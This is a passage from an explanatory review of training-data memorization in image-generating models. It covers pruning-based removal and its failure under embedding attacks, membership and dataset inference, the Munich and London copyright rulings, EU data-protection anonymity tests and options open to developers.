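All of these rates depend on comparing whole pictures, which can miss a copied object in a new setting. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which SprintML's two leaders co-authored, introduced a measure called FB-Mem to detect such cases. It separates each picture's foreground from its background and compares the whole pictures first, then the foregrounds, then the backgrounds. The distinction matters because a copied background is often harmless, whereas a copied foreground may be a protected character or product.

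Di and colleagues generated five images for each of the 500 prompts before and after applying several methods, including NeMo and Wanda. Most methods removed over 90 percent of verbatim copies and most copied backgrounds, but copied foregrounds persisted. These foregrounds appeared with the original prompts, without any search for altered embeddings.

Di and colleagues also found that one prompt can reproduce several training images. With 20 generations per prompt, some prompts matched as many as 17 training images. This undermines the idea that each pair of prompt and picture has a fixed set of neurons, so they grouped similar prompts and switched off all the neurons that NeMo had found for any prompt in the group. Their scale gives 2 points when a verbatim copy disappears completely and 0.5 when a copied foreground remains. The grouped variant averaged 0.83, compared with 0.79 for Wanda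 and 0.74 for NeMo. The gain is small, and some pictures still came out as verbatim copies.

Kowalczuk and colleagues later combined this kind of measurement with DoRI for the template cases. Altered embeddings raised the rate of copied foregrounds from 0.00 to 0.35 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.24 after Wanda. After adversarial fine-tuning, the rate was 0.07, the same as for images the original model had never memorized.

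### Evidence from other groups

Work on text embeddings helps explain why so few neurons can block a prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.4 represents every prompt as 77 tokens (words or parts of words) and pads shorter ones by repeating the end-of-text marker. Its text encoder, CLIP, learned to summarize the whole sentence at that marker, so a short prompt gives the image generator dozens of near-identical summaries.

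Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested which of these embeddings matter by setting some of them to zero. The new image's similarity to the one from the unaltered prompt was 0.42 with the word embeddings zeroed, 0.95 with the original end marker zeroed, and 0.07 with the repeated markers zeroed. NeMo averages each neuron's activation over all tokens, so for short prompts it may mostly select neurons that respond to the repeated markers. That would fit the view that NeMo interrupts a trigger. Zeroing embeddings has the same limitation, since it leaves the image generator's weights unchanged.

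Kim and No go further and argue that the repeated markers, more than duplicated training data, explain why Stable Diffusion v1.4 copies much more than v2.1, which fills up short prompts with a neutral token instead. But v2.1 also has a different text encoder and more carefully deduplicated training data, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the markers.

*Unconsciously Forget* (2025) reports that pruning a small part of a model can largely prevent it from generating copyrighted content, which suggests that memorization can be separated from the rest of the model. But NeMo looked similarly successful before DoRI, so this result alone is weak evidence about where memorized images are stored.

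In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied LoRAs, small sets of additional weights that users train on a few pictures to teach a model a new style or character. They split each LoRA into directions, which are patterns of change across all the weights of a layer, and measured how well each direction aligns with the main directions of the original model. To create strong memorization, they put 50 copies of each of 50 test images into the training data. Keeping only the well-aligned directions reduced copying of these images to the original model's level, while keeping only the poorly aligned ones preserved the copying.

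A direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so memorization could be spread over many neurons, as Kowalczuk and colleagues argue, and still be confined to a few removable directions. The evidence for this is limited to LoRAs, which are small additions to a model, trained on few pictures, and the filter was only partly effective in the broader tests. With LoRAs trained on Pokémon pictures, it lowered similarity to the training images from 0.76 to 0.54. These scores also don't show whether altered embeddings would bring the pictures back.

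Gu, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *TACO* that signs that part of an image is memorized become pronounced late in denoising and stay in the same place from step to step. NeMo's score uses only the first step, so it may miss some partial copies.

### One model and one list of prompts

Nearly all the evidence about neurons comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, because it is the only one with a large public list of memorized prompts. Researchers built that list by looking for captions that reproduce training images, so it favors images the model copies readily, many of them heavily duplicated. It may be poor evidence about images the model retains more weakly.

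The list of 500 prompts also has errors. Kim and No found that some prompts reproduce a training image only for certain seeds, and that others produce badly degraded pictures or pictures that match a different training image than the intended one. They kept only 86 and added 372 from another collection.

There is little evidence from newer models. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion v2 in 2024. Kowalczuk and colleagues later identified 32 clear cases in v2.0, so the rate of 0.06 after fine-tuning corresponds to two pictures. Di and colleagues ran the 500 prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and saw no significant memorization, but they note that this model may have memorized different images. Researchers can't run the same tests on Stable Diffusion 3 until someone compiles a list of those images.

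## What do the findings mean for privacy, copyright and training data?

### What data owners can prove

Most training images never reappear in a model's output, so an artist who suspects a developer of using their work usually has no copy to show as evidence. Membership inference, which tests whether an image was in the training set, barely works for single images on large diffusion models. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) ran four existing tests on eight such models and let each test wrongly flag 1 percent of the images outside the training set. At that setting, random guessing would also flag 1 percent of the training images. The four tests averaged between 1.0 and 2.2 percent, and the best result on any model was 5.6 percent.

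*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reported a far higher detection rate on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and colleagues could compare small models they had trained themselves. A single training run of Stable Diffusion costs about $600,000, so data owners can't copy that approach.

CDI, short for Copyrighted Data Identification, tests a whole collection instead. The owner supplies the published images they suspect the developer used, along with similar images they never published. For each image, CDI takes several measurements of the model's behavior, such as how well it predicts the noise at ten levels of corruption. It uses some of the images to fit a simple classifier that combines the measurements into one score, then compares the two sets' average scores on the remaining images. If the published images score significantly higher, the model probably trained on at least some of them.

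Testing many images together can reveal a difference that is too small to detect in one image. Suppose training images score 0.1 standard deviations higher than other images on average. With two sets of n images, the gap between their average scores has a standard error of √(2/n), or about 0.043 for 1,100 images per set. A gap of 0.1 is then 2.3 standard errors, just enough for a p-value of 0.01. If the gap were half as large, the owner would need four times as many images.

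For two text-to-image models trained on COCO's 80,000 images, CDI reached p < 0.01 with 70 and 200 suspect images. Five models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images required between 1,000 and 6,000. Dubiński and colleagues describe p < 0.01 as more than 99 percent confidence. It means that a collection not used in training would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time, which isn't the same as a 99 percent chance that the owner is right.

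CDI gave no false alarms in the experiments, where collections of unseen images had average p-values of about 0.4. For some models, it still worked when more than half, or even more than 80 percent, of the suspect images hadn't been in the training set.

The required data and access are harder to get outside the laboratory. The experiments used as many unpublished images as suspect ones, so a photographer might need thousands of unpublished pictures. The researchers took their unpublished images from the test sets of ImageNet and COCO, which closely resemble the training sets. An artist's unpublished sketches may differ from the finished works, and the model could respond differently to them for that reason alone. CDI also needs at least the model's noise predictions, which a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide. In CISPA's press release on CDI (2025), Kowalczuk acknowledges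 the strict data criteria, and the release describes CDI as mainly a theoretical proof of concept. A negative result is also inconclusive, so a developer can't use it to show that a collection was left out of the training data.

In *Amplifying Membership Signal Through Chained Regeneration*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) still describe the signals behind many current tests as weak, both for single images and for datasets.

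A model's own pictures create another difficulty once they circulate online. In *MGI*, a SprintML paper, Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026) found that membership tests tend to misclassify a model's outputs as its training images, because the model assigns both a high probability. Their method, Data Circuit Breaker, also checks how accurately the model's autoencoder, which compresses and restores pictures, reproduces an image. The autoencoder reproduces generated pictures with less error because they have already passed through it.

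The researchers tested this on 169 memorized images and the model's near copies of them. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, Data Circuit Breaker correctly identified 93.5 percent, compared with 0 to 3 percent for three earlier methods. This matters for evidence because a picture found online may be a copy the model made, and a high membership score wouldn't show that.

### Training images from autoregressive models

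Some newer image generators leak far more about their training images than diffusion models do. An image autoregressive model turns a picture into a sequence of tokens and predicts them step by step, much as a language model predicts words. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested eleven of these models, all trained on ImageNet. The table gives results for the largest model of each family and for the smallest VAR model. The detection rate is the share of training images that the test flags when it wrongly flags 1 percent of other images.

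| Model | Detection rate | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 94.57% | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | 49.80% | 36 |
| MAR-H | 3.40% | 5 |
| VAR-d16 | 3.05% | 0 |
| Most exposed diffusion model | 6.38% | not tested |

Model size clearly matters, since VAR-d16, a smaller version of VAR-d30, leaked about as little as a diffusion model. Design seems to matter too. MAR generates its tokens with a small diffusion component, and even its largest version had a low detection rate.

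The comparison between autoregressive and diffusion models is somewhat uneven because the researchers used the strongest attack available for each type, not the same attack on both. When they ran one simple test on both types, it beat guessing on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models. This supports the finding that autoregressive models leak more about their training data, but not the size of the difference.

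The researchers recovered the images by giving the model the beginning of each training picture and letting it complete the rest, so they already had the originals. They counted a result only if it was nearly identical to the original, and the procedure never reproduced an image from outside the training set. The model must therefore have retained the missing parts, but a user who types a prompt wouldn't necessarily obtain these pictures. Many of them have unusual backgrounds, and the researchers recovered five of them from both VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL. Like SprintML's results for encoders, this suggests that some pictures are easier to memorize than others.

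### Does a model contain a copy of the work?

Copyright law gives owners control over copies, so it matters whether a model that can reproduce a work also contains a copy of it. Courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers to this question one week apart in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT 4 and 4o reproduced song lyrics by its members. According to the editorial headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorization by comparing the original work with the model's answer to a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* summarizes that the court found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. The court also considered the model's storage of the lyrics as probability values irrelevant.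 In its view, the lyrics have a physical form in the model's parameters and users can make them perceptible again, which is enough for a reproduction under German law.

European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to preparing the training data but not to training the model.

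The same court extended this reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works in an altered, imperfect form (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). It found infringement in the training, the memorization inside the model, the offering of the model to the public, and the outputs. Suno faces fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation of the court's order (LG München I, 2026) and must also pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026).

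The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" in the form of the model. The judge accepted that something intangible can be such a copy but held that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

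The two courts had different evidence. In Munich, the judges could compare lyrics with outputs. In London, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. William Fry points out that Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stores its pictures. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, likewise describes the finding about storage as based on the evidence in the case. The judgment therefore only weakly supports the general claim that image models hold no copies. The DoRI experiments found strong signs that two versions of Stable Diffusion retain particular training images, but nobody has shown that Getty's photographs are among them.

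Neither line of reasoning is settled. Förster (2026) noted in April that OpenAI's case was on appeal and that some German legal scholars agreed with the court about copies in the model. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* also lists an appeal in the English case.

Critics of the Munich decision have used memorization research against it. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, argues that memorization arises from representations distributed across a model, and that a model that can reproduce a work doesn't necessarily store it. The post cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per parameter.

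Neither point seems decisive. DoRI suggests that memorized images are hard to locate, but a work can be spread over many parameters and still be recoverable. A small average capacity also leaves plenty of room for particular works. A song text of 2,000 characters might compress to 4,000 bits, which at 3.6 bits per parameter would fit into about 1,100 of a model's billions of parameters.

The critics are right that reproducing a work doesn't by itself prove that the model stored it, since the image can come from the altered embedding that a long DoRI search produces. The Munich court largely avoided this problem by relying on simple prompts, because a short prompt can't contain a song's full lyrics. A copyright owner who relied on altered embeddings would need controls like those in DoRI, namely a limited search and a comparison with images from outside the training set.

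SSLMem scores are even further from this kind of proof, because an encoder produces no picture to compare with the original. None of these rulings addressed the separate question of whether a memorizing encoder contains a copy in the legal sense.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

European data protection law applies to information about identifiable people, so a developer has much to gain from showing that a trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national data protection authorities, set out a test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For every person in the training data, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else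 is reasonably likely to use.

The Board says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and wants authorities to decide case by case. Authorities may demand more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use. If a developer used personal data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the Board considers that data protection law wouldn't apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data.

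The Board bases this partly on memorization research, and its notes cite studies of training data extraction, membership inference and memorization in language models. None of the works in those notes comes from SprintML, so applying the group's findings to the test is an inference. They do closely fit the Board's warning that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. In NeMo, a pruned model usually passed when researchers used the original prompts but failed almost completely when they altered the embeddings.

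It's less clear whether an attack like DoRI counts as a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. It needs the model's weights, which anyone can download for Stable Diffusion, but it also needs the picture. Someone who already has a photograph of a person learns little about that person's appearance by recovering it. But they could learn that the photograph was in the training data, which might be sensitive if, for example, the dataset came from a clinic. Needing the picture is less of an obstacle for copyright, because the copyright owner has the original and wants to show that the model holds a copy.

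Encoders may also fall under the Board's test, although they can't output a picture. The Board mentions membership inference as a risk and says that personal data can include statistical guesses about a person, accurate or not. The Déjà Vu test seems more relevant than SSLMem, because it shows what someone could infer about a training image. But the inferences in the published experiments were mostly about which object was in the picture, and most such facts aren't personal.

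### What developers can do

A developer who receives a valid request to delete a person's photograph can't assume that pruning the released model is enough, because the photograph may still be in the weights, as DoRI showed. In that case, pruning has stopped the usual prompt from reproducing the photograph but hasn't deleted the personal data. No authority or court in the sources above has ruled on this situation, so it is a legal risk rather than an established violation.

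The alternatives are difficult too. Retraining without the photograph would reliably remove it if the developer also found all its copies. But *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* notes that retraining is often too expensive, and that general-purpose methods for making models forget were either unstable or failed. Adversarial fine-tuning did much better under DoRI, though longer searches still recovered some images.

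Removal tests should therefore go beyond the original captions. Thorough testers would use several random seeds, reworded prompts and altered embeddings, include images from outside the training set as a control, and report how long they searched. They should also compare foregrounds separately, because Di and colleagues found that copied objects often remain when the full copy disappears. Altered embeddings are less of a risk for a developer that serves a model only through prompts than for one that publishes the weights, unless the weights leak.

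The copyright chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to adopt appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content. It also asks them to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users about such uses in the documentation. Because these commitments concern outputs, pruning or a filter that blocks copied pictures could help meet them even if the weights still hold the images. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the stored copy would still be a separate infringement.

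Developers can also correct captions before training. In SprintML's CLIP experiments, pairs with wrong captions had the highest memorization scores, so correcting them should reduce this kind of memorization and might make the encoder more accurate. The researchers tested shuffled and additional captions rather than a large-scale correction, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Even with better captions, the image encoder might still memorize details of individual pictures.

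Removing duplicates is another option, and may partly explain why researchers have found far fewer memorized images in Stable Diffusion v2 than in v1.4. Exact matching isn't enough, since it would miss near copies such as Webster's furniture pictures.

Memorized images are also rare overall. The 698 pictures recovered from VAR-d30 are about 0.05 percent of its training set, though a longer search might find more. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports that the link between generated images and individual training images weakens as the dataset grows, so with large training sets, most outputs may not depend noticeably on any particular picture. This counts against treating every generated picture as a disguised copy, but it doesn't help a developer whose model does reproduce a particular photograph, because copyright protects each work separately and the EDPB's test applies to every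 person in the data.

Differential privacy greatly reduced the accuracy of SprintML's encoders. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that adding noise to the outputs of VAR and RAR models made attacks less successful but also substantially reduced performance. MAR's performance fell relatively little, but MAR was already the least exposed of the three. Since so few images are at risk, developers will usually lose less performance by finding and treating duplicates, bad captions and memorized images. This protects only the images they find, so developers who train on medical or other sensitive images may still have to accept lower accuracy in return for a guarantee that covers every image.
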